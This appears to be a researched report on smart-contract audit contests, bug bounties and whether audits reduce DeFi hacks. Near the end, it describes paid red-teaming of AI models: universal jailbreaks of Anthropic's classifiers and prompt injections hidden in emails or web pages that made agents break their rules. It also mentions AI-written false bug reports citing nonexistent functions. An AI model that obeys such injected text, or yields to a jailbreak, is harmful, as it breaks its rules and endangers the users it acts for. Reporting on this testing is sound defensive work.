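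The early bonus gave the engineers more time to fix flaws and discouraged testers from delaying their reports. It also favoured flaws that were quick to find. An obscure interaction that took three weeks to understand would earn half as many points as an equally severe flaw reported in the first few days. That trade-off may have been reasonable with a launch approaching.

The $2 million was a maximum. According to Sherlock, the platform that hosted the contest, the worst valid flaw determined the size of the pool: $50,000 for a Low, $200,000 for a Medium, $500,000 for a High and the full $2 million for a Critical. Testers found four Highs and no Criticals, so they shared $500,000. Testers found severe flaws that the Foundation's staff had missed despite reviewing the code extensively. The engineers fixed all the reported issues before the upgrade went live on 3 December 2025.

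*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) reports that 101 of the 366 submissions were valid, so judges rejected nearly three in four. Most of the valid reports were informational, meaning that they suggested improvements with no direct effect on security. (The paper counts five high-severity findings, while Sherlock counts four.)

Sherlock reported more than 510 participants, but the contest received only 366 submissions, 54 of them from one entrant. At most 313 participants therefore submitted anything. At least 197 others either found nothing worth reporting or never searched.

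Code4rena announced its closure about seven months after the Fusaka contest ended. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026) reported that Immunefi, a rival platform, would take on Code4rena's bug-bounty customers, but gave no reason for the closure. A summary of a report by the news site The Block, *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, mentions a surge in hacks and a fall in the money held in blockchain finance as background, without saying that they caused the closure. Zero fees, conditional pools and cheap AI are all plausible explanations, but neither source attributes the closure to any of them.

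The closure of one platform also doesn't show that contests had stopped working. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) lists a contest that ran from 21 April to 4 May 2026 with pools totaling $250,000. It covered 190,000 lines of code, so the sponsor offered about $1.30 a line, compared with about $20 for the typical contest that Tong described. The comparison is rough because the kinds of code differ. Still, two weeks is very little time for people to read 190,000 lines without help from software.

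### AI enters the contests

One entrant in the Fusaka contest was largely automated. Kamba and Sannai built a system that turned Ethereum's written specifications into a checklist and checked the 11 programs in the contest against it. When the system found a problem in one program, it looked for the same mistake in the others. A person spent about 10 minutes reviewing each result and another 30 minutes finishing each report worth submitting.

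The judges accepted 17 of the system's 54 reports, a slightly better rate than the contest average. But 16 of those were informational and the other was low-severity. The system missed every high- and medium-severity issue. More than half of its rejected reports made wrong assumptions about what an attacker could do, for example by treating a component as hostile when it was trusted under the contest rules. After the contest, the researchers gave an improved version an explicit list of what to trust and ran it on part of the code. It found two of the three high-severity issues there.

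A year later, an AI system called LucidScan came third among 896 submitters in a public contest with a $50,000 pool. Xue, Gu and colleagues entered the system in the contest, which ended in November 2026, and report the results in *Shuttle* (2026). LucidScan found six of the eight High flaws, tying for the most by any entrant, and 28 of the 64 Medium ones. The judges accepted 78 of its 84 reports.

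Third place paid $1,136, or about $14 an hour for a person who worked on the contest full-time for two weeks. When Xue and colleagues tested LucidScan on other projects, each scan cost an average of $4.92 in model usage fees. The contest entry cost more than the scan alone because it also required work to remove duplicates, apply the contest's rules and prove that each flaw was real.

Cheap scans further reduce the payout for flaws that many entrants find. Thirteen entrants reported one of the High flaws that LucidScan found. The contest's payout rule isn't public, but under Code4rena's formula each of the 13 would have received about 0.11 shares, compared with 10 for a sole finder. If hundreds of entrants run similar software, the flaws it can find will pay almost nothing, and people will be able to earn a living only from the flaws it misses.

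LucidScan missed 38 of the 72 serious flaws in the November contest, and other entrants found all 38. Some of those entrants probably used AI too, so we can't tell how many flaws people found unaided. But a sponsor who had run LucidScan instead of holding the contest would have launched with more than half of the known serious flaws still in the code.

A better plan would be for the sponsor to run several scanners before the contest, fix or list what they find, and save the prize pool for everything else. Code4rena's rules already excluded flaws that the sponsor had listed as known issues. Scanning first would keep the pool from paying for flaws that a few dollars of computing could have found, and fewer entrants would submit the output of the same tools. But it would also make a serious finding less likely, so a pool conditional on one would put off even more of the best testers. The sponsor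 would need to guarantee some of the prize money.

Checking reports is now a bigger part of the work. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes bug bounty programmes filling with valuable reports, duplicates and AI-generated rubbish, and predicts that confirming and handling reports will become the bottleneck. The firm sells audits and an AI auditor, so it would benefit if customers agreed. Still, rejecting even a bad report takes a judge some time, while submitting one takes the sender very little effort. Code4rena could suspend testers who sent in "LLM-generated nonsense", and Immunefi's spring contest required a working demonstration of each flaw and an identity check. Both requirements make junk harder to submit, and the identity check also makes it harder to enter twice.

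Firms that used to sell people's time have started to sell automated scans. Zellic introduced an autonomous auditor called V12 in September 2025, while it still owned Code4rena. It advertised that V12 could detect bugs that earlier audits had missed and attackers had exploited. zkSecurity said that its AI tools had quickly found real flaws but missed some that its staff found later.

Headcounts are even less informative to a sponsor now than when Tong complained about them. People who read the same code separately may notice different things, but if they give it to the same model, they will often get similar answers. Kamba and Sannai suggest that programming teams that rely on similar models may write the same bugs into separate programs. If the testers rely on those models too, they may overlook the same bugs, and 896 testers could amount to far fewer independent searches.

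## Are audited smart contracts hacked less often?

Developers can fix the flaws that testers report, but people who put money into a smart contract care about whether somebody steals their money. Suppose a contract has ten serious flaws, and thieves have a 50% chance of discovering each one that remains. If an audit finds eight of the ten and developers fix them, the chance of a theft only falls from almost 100% to 75%, because a thief needs just one flaw.

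Smart contracts are a good test of whether audits prevent harm, because thefts from them are public. Most of the evidence comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), where services called protocols use smart contracts to do the work of banks and exchanges.

### What happened to 4,108 protocols

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) matched audit reports and a database of more than 300 hacks to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch, and around 4% were hacked within six months of launch. The average hack cost more than $20 million.

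In the simplest comparison, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of being hacked than unaudited ones, even after adjusting for features such as size and type of service. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

Audits probably don't cause hacks. Landsman and colleagues compare the result to how neighbourhoods with more crime tend to have more police stations. Protocols were more likely to hire an auditor if they ran on several blockchains or relied on oracles, services that supply outside data such as prices. Both features create more opportunities for attack.

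This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 risky protocols each have an 8% chance of being hacked without an audit, and 1,000 simple ones each have a 2% chance. An audit halves the risk, but 80% of the risky protocols buy one and only 20% of the simple ones do.

| | Audited protocols | Hacks among them | Unaudited protocols | Hacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
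| Risky | 800 | 32 | 200 | 16 |
| Simple | 200 | 2 | 800 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 | 1,000 | 32 |

The audited group suffers slightly more hacks, although every audit in the example cut the risk in half.

To correct for selection, the researchers paired audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar recorded features. The differences in the likelihood of a hack and in the money lost then shrank enough that chance could easily explain them. The 95% confidence interval for the matched result runs from about 18% lower odds of a hack for audited protocols to about 62% higher. If the matching worked, the average audit reduces the risk by far less than half, if at all.

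The researchers could match only on what they had recorded, which did not include how complex the code was or how careful the team had been. They therefore also used an FBI notice from August 2022 that told investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. Protocols governed by token-holder votes seem to have responded more strongly than others, which gave the researchers extra audits to study that had little to do with risk. They again found no significant effect, but the standard error was about four times as large as the estimate, so they could not tell whether audits were very effective or useless.

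Code audits also can't prevent every kind of theft. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) lists stolen private keys, which work like passwords, among the main causes of the biggest thefts of 2021 and 2022. If the data count such thefts as hacks, they understate how well audits catch flaws in code.

### Top firms and bounty hunters

Landsman and colleagues also compared fixed-fee audit firms with bounty hunters, who earn money for each flaw they find and mostly work after launch. They conclude that bounties were associated with fewer hacks, as were audits by "top-tier" firms, but not audits in general.

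Evidence is mixed on whether contracts audited by top-tier firms are hacked less often. "Top-tier" here means the three firms with the largest recent market share, so it measures popularity. One correction for selection found no significant difference between these firms and the rest. Two other tests favoured the top-tier firms. One used differences between blockchains, and the other used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which teams with public code repositories became less likely to hire a top-tier firm. The second test assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks only by changing who hired which auditor. But the researchers explain the change in hiring by saying that these teams were using ChatGPT to check their code, which could have changed the number of hacks directly.

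Protocols also had fewer hacks once they had a bounty programme, but timing could explain much of this. Nearly 80% of hacks came within six months of launch. A protocol that starts a bounty in its eighth month has already survived the most dangerous period, so it would look safer with a bounty even if nobody found a bug through it. Other protocols start a bounty because they have just been hacked. The listed controls do not include a protocol's age.

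The ChatGPT test also produced an estimate for bounties, but it is too large to believe. It implies that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack over six months by 28 percentage points, when only 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months.

Lyandres (2024) summarises the same project more cautiously in *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, calling the evidence "descriptive" and repeating that an audit at launch had no significant association with later breaches or losses. Lyandres writes that top-tier firms and bounties "help sustain trust and resilience", but does not say that they reduced hacks.

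### The same word for very different work

An average over all audits may hide a lot, because what firms sell as an audit varies widely. Accounting researchers collected 8,749 audit reports by 99 firms from 2017 to mid-2023. They found no common standard for what to check, how to grade a flaw or what to include in the report. The average report listed 6.7 issues, fewer than one of them major. Clients fixed about two-thirds of the major issues before the report came out.

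Firms with a top rating from an outside reviewer reported roughly nine more issues than other firms. The rating is partly based on how thorough a firm's reports are, which accounts for some of that gap. But top-rated firms did not list more items as checked than other firms did, so a customer could not have used the length of the checklist to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

TechRate produced about a fifth of all the reports, more than any other firm. It charged as little as $250 and typically reported no issues, while reports by CertiK, a better-known firm, listed 12 on average. Both firms' clients count the same in a study that records only whether a protocol was audited.

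*Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) found similar inconsistency in 160 reports from 26 of the most prolific firms. The reports often didn't make clear which version of the code the auditor had read, or whether anyone had checked the fixes. Practice converged only slightly between 2018 and 2025.

### Higher prices without lower risk

Investors still seem to like audits. The study of 8,749 audit reports has token prices around only 303 audits, mostly of larger projects. Over windows of one to five days after a report came out, the project's token rose by an average of 2.8% to 4.6%. After subtracting Bitcoin's price change, the rise was 2.2% to 3.4%, and it was not statistically significant over the three-day window.

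An audit report can raise a token's price without making the code any harder to exploit, because an audit is some evidence that the project is honest. Suppose investors value a token at $1 if the project is honest and at nothing if it is a scam, and they think 80% of such projects are honest. They will pay 80 cents. If scammers are a bit less likely than honest projects to buy audits, news of an audit might raise the investors' estimate to 83%, and the price would rise by nearly 4%.

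The price can also rise because investors overrate audits, or because news of the audit coincides with other good news. Projects often commission an audit before a launch, after a major update or before raising funds. The study found no difference in returns between reports that listed many issues and reports that listed few, which suggests that investors were not reading closely. Ignoring the number of issues may be sensible, since a long list can mean bad code or a diligent auditor, but it gives auditors little reward for finding more.

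An audit may even make theft more tempting. Landsman and colleagues cite several studies in which audited protocols attracted more deposits. If an audit removes some flaws but doubles the deposits, thieves have more reason to look for the flaws that remain.

Feng, Hitsch and colleagues interviewed users of these protocols for *DeFi Auditing*. The users thought audits were necessary, partly because an audit shows that a project is willing to make an effort on security, but most also thought that audits did not work well enough. They complained that quality varied between firms, and that auditors concentrated on technical faults and neglected the business logic, meaning what the program was supposed to do. Some could not understand the reports or find what they needed in them, and they knew little about the steps of an audit. These users can easily learn that a project has been audited, but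 they will struggle to judge whether the audit was good.

### How Balancer lost more than $100 million

On 3 November 2025, thieves stole about $128 million from Balancer, a protocol for swapping digital assets, according to an estimate reported in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). Few protocols had been checked more heavily. CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* counted 11 audits. Four firms had examined parts of the code, and Balancer also ran bug bounties. The thieves exploited a small rounding error that had been in the code for about four years.

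Three of the audit firms published explanations within four days, and each described a different gap.

**The code changed.** Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, wrote that their firm finished its second audit on 10 September 2021. Ten days later, Balancer added the type of pool that thieves later robbed. According to a comment in the older code, the rounding was harmless unless a programmer replaced a particular function, and the new pool replaced it. But by the firm's own timeline, another pool had introduced the same problem on 16 July, more than five weeks before the second audit began. That pool was outside the agreed scope, so the audit's scope mattered as well as its timing.

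**The code was out of scope.** Trail of Bits reviewed the vulnerable type of pool in September 2022 and stated in its report that it had excluded the library of mathematical functions the pool relied on. Anyone who heard only that Trail of Bits had audited the pool would not have known about the exclusion.

**The auditor missed the flaw.** Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes its 2022 review, which used formal verification, in which software proves that a program always obeys a stated rule. Certora proved, for example, that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets to it, but none of the rules it proved covered rounding. Certora now says that two more rules would have caught the error. One is that swapping an asset for another and back should never make a profit.

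In October 2021, Trail of Bits had already reported a rounding problem in a related type of pool, but gave it an "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. The firm now says that the thieves used the same vulnerability. It has since tightened its ratings. Balancer got a "Moderate" for arithmetic, but code without a thorough approach to rounding would now get a "Weak".

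These firms all had reputations to protect, but their accounts are compatible. Each firm could be right about its own work while the public badly overestimated what the audits covered between them. Brundage and his co-authors warned about this "abstraction error" in AI audits.

Other thefts fit the same pattern. Qasse and colleagues describe a $14.5 million loss at Team Finance through a function that its developers added after the audit. At Uranium Finance, an auditor rated an arithmetic bug as low severity. The developers later realised it was critical and wrote a fix, but a thief took about $50 million before they replaced the live version.

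Feng and colleagues looked at 43 audited projects that attackers had exploited by April 2022. In 25 cases the audit report did not mention the type of flaw involved, in 11 the auditor looked for it but missed it, and in seven the report mentioned it. Only two of those seven projects had fixed the problem. A better search might have helped the 11, but most of the others needed a wider audit scope or a client who acted on the report.

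Auditors do find important flaws. OpenZeppelin says it has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before launch, and any thefts this prevented would not appear in data on hacks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists three flaws in a newer version of Balancer that could have let an attacker empty its central vault. The thieves of November 2025 could not use the rounding error against that version.

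### After a hack

Customers punish auditors for hacks, but not for long. Landsman and colleagues found that when a protocol was hacked, its auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, or roughly a fifth of a leading firm's average share. They detected no significant loss after six months or a year.

The victims usually looked for more protection. Those that had used a smaller audit firm or none became more likely to hire a top-tier one, while those already with a top-tier firm showed no significant tendency to leave. Their chance of starting a bounty programme within six months rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. In the six months after a large theft, new protocols that relied on oracles also became more likely to choose a top-tier auditor, by about five percentage points relative to other new protocols. The top tier consists of the firms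 with the most customers, so much of this demand went to the best-known firms, which may not have been the most careful.

After a hack, an auditor's market share may depend as much on its public response as on its original audit. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before a thief took more than $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a detailed technical explanation within 48 hours. Its market share dropped from about 35% to 25%, then recovered, and it remained the market leader. PeckShield posted live updates on the stolen money but never fully regained its share. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from between 15% and 20% to below 5%. Three firms are too few to prove that their public responses caused these differences. If they did, customers were choosing auditors for how well they explained a theft, which is a different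 skill from preventing one.

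## Do bigger bounties find more flaws, and does the model work for AI?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Unlike an audit contest, it usually has no end date and no shared prize pool. It normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who reports the same flaw a day later gets nothing. The sponsor's bill depends on what people find, and its own staff often decide which reports are valid.

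Smart contracts with bounties suffered fewer hacks, but the timing of the bounties could explain much of the difference. A better test is to change the size of the bounties and see what people find, as Google did in July 2024.

### Google triples its top rewards

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) is a study from inside Google of an increase in the company's bounties, based on non-public records. Rewards in Google's main bounty programme had barely changed since 2013 when the company raised the maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. The data cover 957 bugs reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. Google's reviewers had already removed duplicates and reports that were not security flaws.

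For comparison, the researchers used two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for its open-source software. These supplied 367 bugs from 199 people. The comparison is imperfect because the average payment in these programmes still rose by 76%.

The main programme received about 35 bugs a month before the change and 48 after it, a rise of 37%. The comparison programmes rose by 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce a 37% rise, but statistical tests for a jump in July 2024 found no firm evidence of one. The rise also disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme that October. They note that a large grant drew some of the best searchers away from the remaining programme in December, so this check is also inconclusive.

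The results look different for the bugs Google most wanted. The researchers calculated each kind of bug's elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that both rose by the same percentage.

| Kind of bug | Found per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
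|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report ("high merit") | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For "Tier 0" bugs, those in services where a flaw could have global impact, the elasticity was 7.24. People had reported hardly any of these before the change, and they reported three more a month after it. The interval is very wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were so few bugs. Still, this was the only category with a statistically significant jump at the time of the change, and Wang and colleagues call it their closest thing to causal evidence.

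Tier is where a bug is, severity is how bad the attack is, and merit is how good the report is. Higher pay came with a large shift in where people searched and how well they reported bugs, but a much smaller change in the number of severe bugs. The share of bugs in tier 2, which covers ordinary Google services, fell by about half. This suggests that a sponsor can use money to direct attention to the part of a system it worries about most.

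Each extra bug cost Google roughly $11,500. Its monthly bill, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The cost per extra bug was nearly three times the new average payment because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway. The spending may still have been worth it if one of the extra bugs would have let an attacker take over Google accounts.

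Veterans of the programme produced much of the gain in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. None of that group had moved from the comparison programmes. Some may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. If AI developers outbid each other for the same few experts, each can truthfully report that a higher bounty worked even though the total amount of searching hardly changes.

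### Why newcomers matter

Finds of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because people had already found the easier ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Finds there followed a similar pattern, surging in the weeks after a launch and then declining. On the fitted curve, the weekly rate after a year was about a fifth of the rate in the first week.

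Each person also gets diminishing returns from searching the same programme. Rewards tended to rise for later bugs, but the chance of finding another fell faster, so by the tenth find the expected payoff from staying was about a third of its starting level. Searchers did better by moving between programmes, and they did move. Each new launch coincided with about one or two fewer reports a month at each existing programme.

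Maillart and colleagues explain this by supposing that each person brings a particular set of skills and habits, finds the flaws those can reveal, and then gets stuck. A newcomer with different habits can then find more in the same code, so they advise sponsors to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping the top performers from previous years.

In the HackerOne data, a programme with twice as many searchers had slightly more than twice as many finds. This doesn't show that doubling the number of searchers would double the finds, because programmes with more flaws or better pay probably attract more people. The audit contests described earlier showed diminishing returns as more testers joined. Google's experience falls somewhere between the two, because newcomers helped a great deal, but the help came from only a few of them. The HackerOne data also end in early 2016, when a new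 searcher usually brought a new way of searching, whereas today a hundred newcomers may all be using the same AI model.

### What it costs to read the reports

A bounty sponsor pays only for valid flaws, but its staff have to read every report. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) how a team of seven handled three or four reports a week. Most reports were not security problems, but assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

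As in audit contests, AI made false reports much easier to write but no easier to check. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine a false report that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up crash record. Someone who knows the code has to look for the function and try to trigger the crash before dismissing a report like that.

Stenberg first tried to discourage these reports without ending the bounty. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project then stopped paying for reports, as Stenberg announced in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*.

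The junk then disappeared, but reports kept arriving. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI junk. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison quotes in *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 records about ten a day over one weekend and the days after it. Nearly all reporters now used AI, and Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months involved it.

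The money may have caused the junk reports, since a person with a chatbot can send a hundred guesses for almost nothing and one lucky payout covers the effort. Google was still paying in the autumn, and *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes its complaint that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. But AI models also improved a lot in early 2026, just as curl stopped paying, so nobody can say how much of the change at curl came from ending the reward.

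The curl case shows that a sponsor can get many valid reports without paying for any. People will search for practice, reputation or publicity when a search costs a few dollars, whereas a reward can decide whether anyone does one that takes weeks of skilled work. Most of what they found at curl was minor, though. Stenberg says the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions in recent years below high severity. Google's results suggest that money still matters for getting people to look in the hardest places, but those results predate useful AI tools.

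### Bounties change their terms

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, estimate what checking reported flaws might cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model produced 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. If an expert charges $100 to $250 an hour and takes between half an hour and two hours per report, checking costs between $255 and $2,545 per accepted flaw. These figures are illustrative and don't measure what Mozilla spent.

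The result depends heavily on the share of valid reports. If that share fell from 20% to 2%, the sponsor would have to check 50 reports for each real flaw, which would cost $2,500 to $25,000. For many flaws, that would be more than the reward.

Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect bounties to pay less for a suspicion and more for a report that saves the sponsor work by including a reliable demonstration, a test and perhaps a fix. All three authors have ties to companies that sell security products, but some of what they predict has already happened. In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, split its bounty in two (GitHub, 2026). Its public programme now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, while an invitation-only programme pays $30,000 or more. People qualify for the invitation-only programme by finding one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low.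 Those without a good enough record on HackerOne may send up to four reports to establish one.

This is close to the opposite of what Maillart and colleagues recommended. GitHub pays more and responds faster to people who have already done well in its program. A newcomer with an unusual way of searching gets a quarter of what they get for a high-severity flaw. The policy is understandable when reviewers are overwhelmed, but over time it could leave GitHub with a loyal group who have already found most of what they can find.

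GitHub also tells newcomers to produce a working proof before they submit a report. That should stop invented flaws, but it no longer shows much effort. Stenberg notes that producing a proof used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes "a prompt or two". In his experience, AI is still bad at judging whether a bug is a security problem and how serious it is, as are human reporters. The sponsor's experts still have to make that judgment, so a working proof may not save them much time.

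Other programmes limited what they would accept. Apple capped the number of open reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In September, Intel stopped paying for reported flaws (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty*, "AI has destroyed the bug bounty"). On 1 October, Google stopped accepting product flaws through its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study, and promised an update in early 2027. The bounty platform HackenProof now sorts 70% of its submissions without a human (CoinLab, 2026, *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports*).

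Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can also read the reports before there is a fix. Ten days after the change, an Anthropic service that scans important free software emailed the team a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In 2025, that many reports would have taken about three months to arrive.

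OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top reward. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the maximum is for exceptional critical finds. According to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026), the company also plans a security sprint with outside researchers. A very large prize for a very rare find fits the forecast by Pesoli and colleagues, and the Tier 0 result at Google gives some reason to think the prize will attract the right people.

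### Paying people to break AI models

These rewards are for the sort of security flaws that any software company might have. AI developers also pay outsiders to make the models themselves misbehave.

Anthropic ran two such tests of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons. In the first, an invitation-only bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to public testing for a week in February 2025.

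This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000, an average of about $15 per hour of work, though nearly everyone earned nothing. The two tests took similar amounts of effort but had different outcomes. The second system may have been weaker, or the public crowd may have included someone with the right idea. Either way, the prototype's clean result did not predict the result for the version that Anthropic could use.

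In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. It chose the participants and required them to keep their work secret, which keeps a working jailbreak away from criminals but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard people tried.

The red-teaming company Gray Swan ran a much larger competition in the spring of 2025, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages or moving money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules.

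A follow-up competition focused on attacks hidden in material an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. No model resisted every attack, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

An ordinary bounty cannot produce a figure like that, because the sponsor sees only the reports people choose to submit. Gray Swan's platform also recorded failed attempts. A customer choosing between two models learns more from their success rates under similar attacks than from knowing that someone broke both. The rates should still be interpreted carefully, since competitors try harder where they think they can win, and a determined criminal may be more skilled than the average entrant.

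### When the fault is a behaviour

Judges of ordinary software flaws argue about severity, but they can usually agree on whether a flaw exists. If a program lets a stranger withdraw someone else's money, the judge can run the demonstration and see whether the money moves. AI models are harder to judge because the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next.

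Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. A judge who tries it three times has an 86% chance of seeing only failures and may reject the report, but a criminal who tries it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A bounty that paid only for attacks that work at least half the time would be much easier to judge, but it would exclude this one. A better rule would have judges try each attack as many times as a real attacker could.

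Judges also have to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. A model might give a vague account of a dangerous process, a detailed account with a mistake that would make the process fail, or facts that are in any textbook. Checking the details takes an expert in the subject, and there are few of them. Anthropic's fixed list of questions made success easier to define, but a list can reward a less serious flaw over a worse one. Someone who gets full answers to only the two most dangerous questions may have found a worse problem than someone who gets mediocre answers to all ten, but would not have a universal jailbreak.

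Paying only the first person to report a flaw is also harder with AI models. Two people who report the same faulty line of code have found one flaw, and a programmer can fix it once. Two differently worded attacks on a model may exploit one weakness or two, and often not even the developer knows which. If the sponsor pays for both, people will submit many rewordings of the same attack. If it pays for only one, people have little reason to test whether the fix works against other wordings. The 60,000 successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition are therefore not 60,000 separate flaws, and there may be no correct way to count the flaws.

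A sponsor can avoid some of these arguments by publishing in advance which behaviour counts, how often it must occur, who will judge the answers, and how much it will pay for a variation on a known attack. It could also pay separately for attacks that defeat a fix. Under any rules, people will search hardest for whatever pays. A bounty for weapons questions gives them no reason to report that the model flatters users into bad decisions, even if they notice it.

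## What does it prove when testers find nothing?

When a bounty or contest ends without a serious finding, either the system has no serious flaw or nobody searched well enough to find one. A reader who knows the detection rate can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each explanation is. Sponsors rarely know that rate, because people who search and find nothing seldom say so. Economists have tried to calculate the rate from what searchers stand to earn.

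### How much searching a prize buys

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a sponsor who offers a single prize to a crowd for finding a flaw. Each person knows what a search would cost them, including the other work they would give up, and decides whether to search. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw. If several find it, the sponsor gives the prize to one of them at random. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) adds the possibility that no flaw exists.

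People search only if they expect to win at least as much as the search costs them. Each extra searcher lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so the crowd stops growing when one more person would expect to lose money. If the sponsor can invite an unlimited number of people, the expected number who search, k, solves

k = (v × m / c) × (1 − e^(−qk)).

Here v is the prize, m is the chance that the flaw exists, c is the lowest cost at which anyone can search, and q is each searcher's chance of finding the flaw if it exists. On average qk people find an existing flaw, and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − e^(−qk). Multiplying both sides of the formula by c shows that the searchers' total costs equal their total expected prize money.

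Suppose the prize is $50,000, the chance of a flaw is 50%, a search costs at least $2,000 and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. Even if the sponsor invites everyone, only about 4.6 people search on average. They would find an existing flaw 37% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 39%.

| Offer | Expected searchers | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Expected payout |
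|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for a real flaw | 4.6 | 37% | 39% | $9,300 |
| $100,000 for a real flaw | 22.3 | 89% | 10% | $44,600 |
| $40,000 for a real flaw, $10,000 for a planted one | 12.0 | 70% | 23% | $23,900 |

Doubling the prize makes the crowd nearly five times as large because $50,000 is barely enough to attract anyone. Someone searching alone would have a 5% chance of winning, so a $40,000 prize would, on average, only just cover the $2,000 cost of searching. With a prize of $40,000 or less, the model predicts that nobody searches, so a clean result leaves the chance of a flaw at 50%.

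This makes it harder for sponsors whose systems look safe to attract searchers. If searchers put the chance of a flaw at 20%, a lone searcher has a 2% chance of winning, and even a $100,000 prize attracts nobody. Conditional prize pools discourage contest testers in the same way. A sponsor who has already fixed the obvious flaws may need to offer a much larger prize to learn anything from another round.

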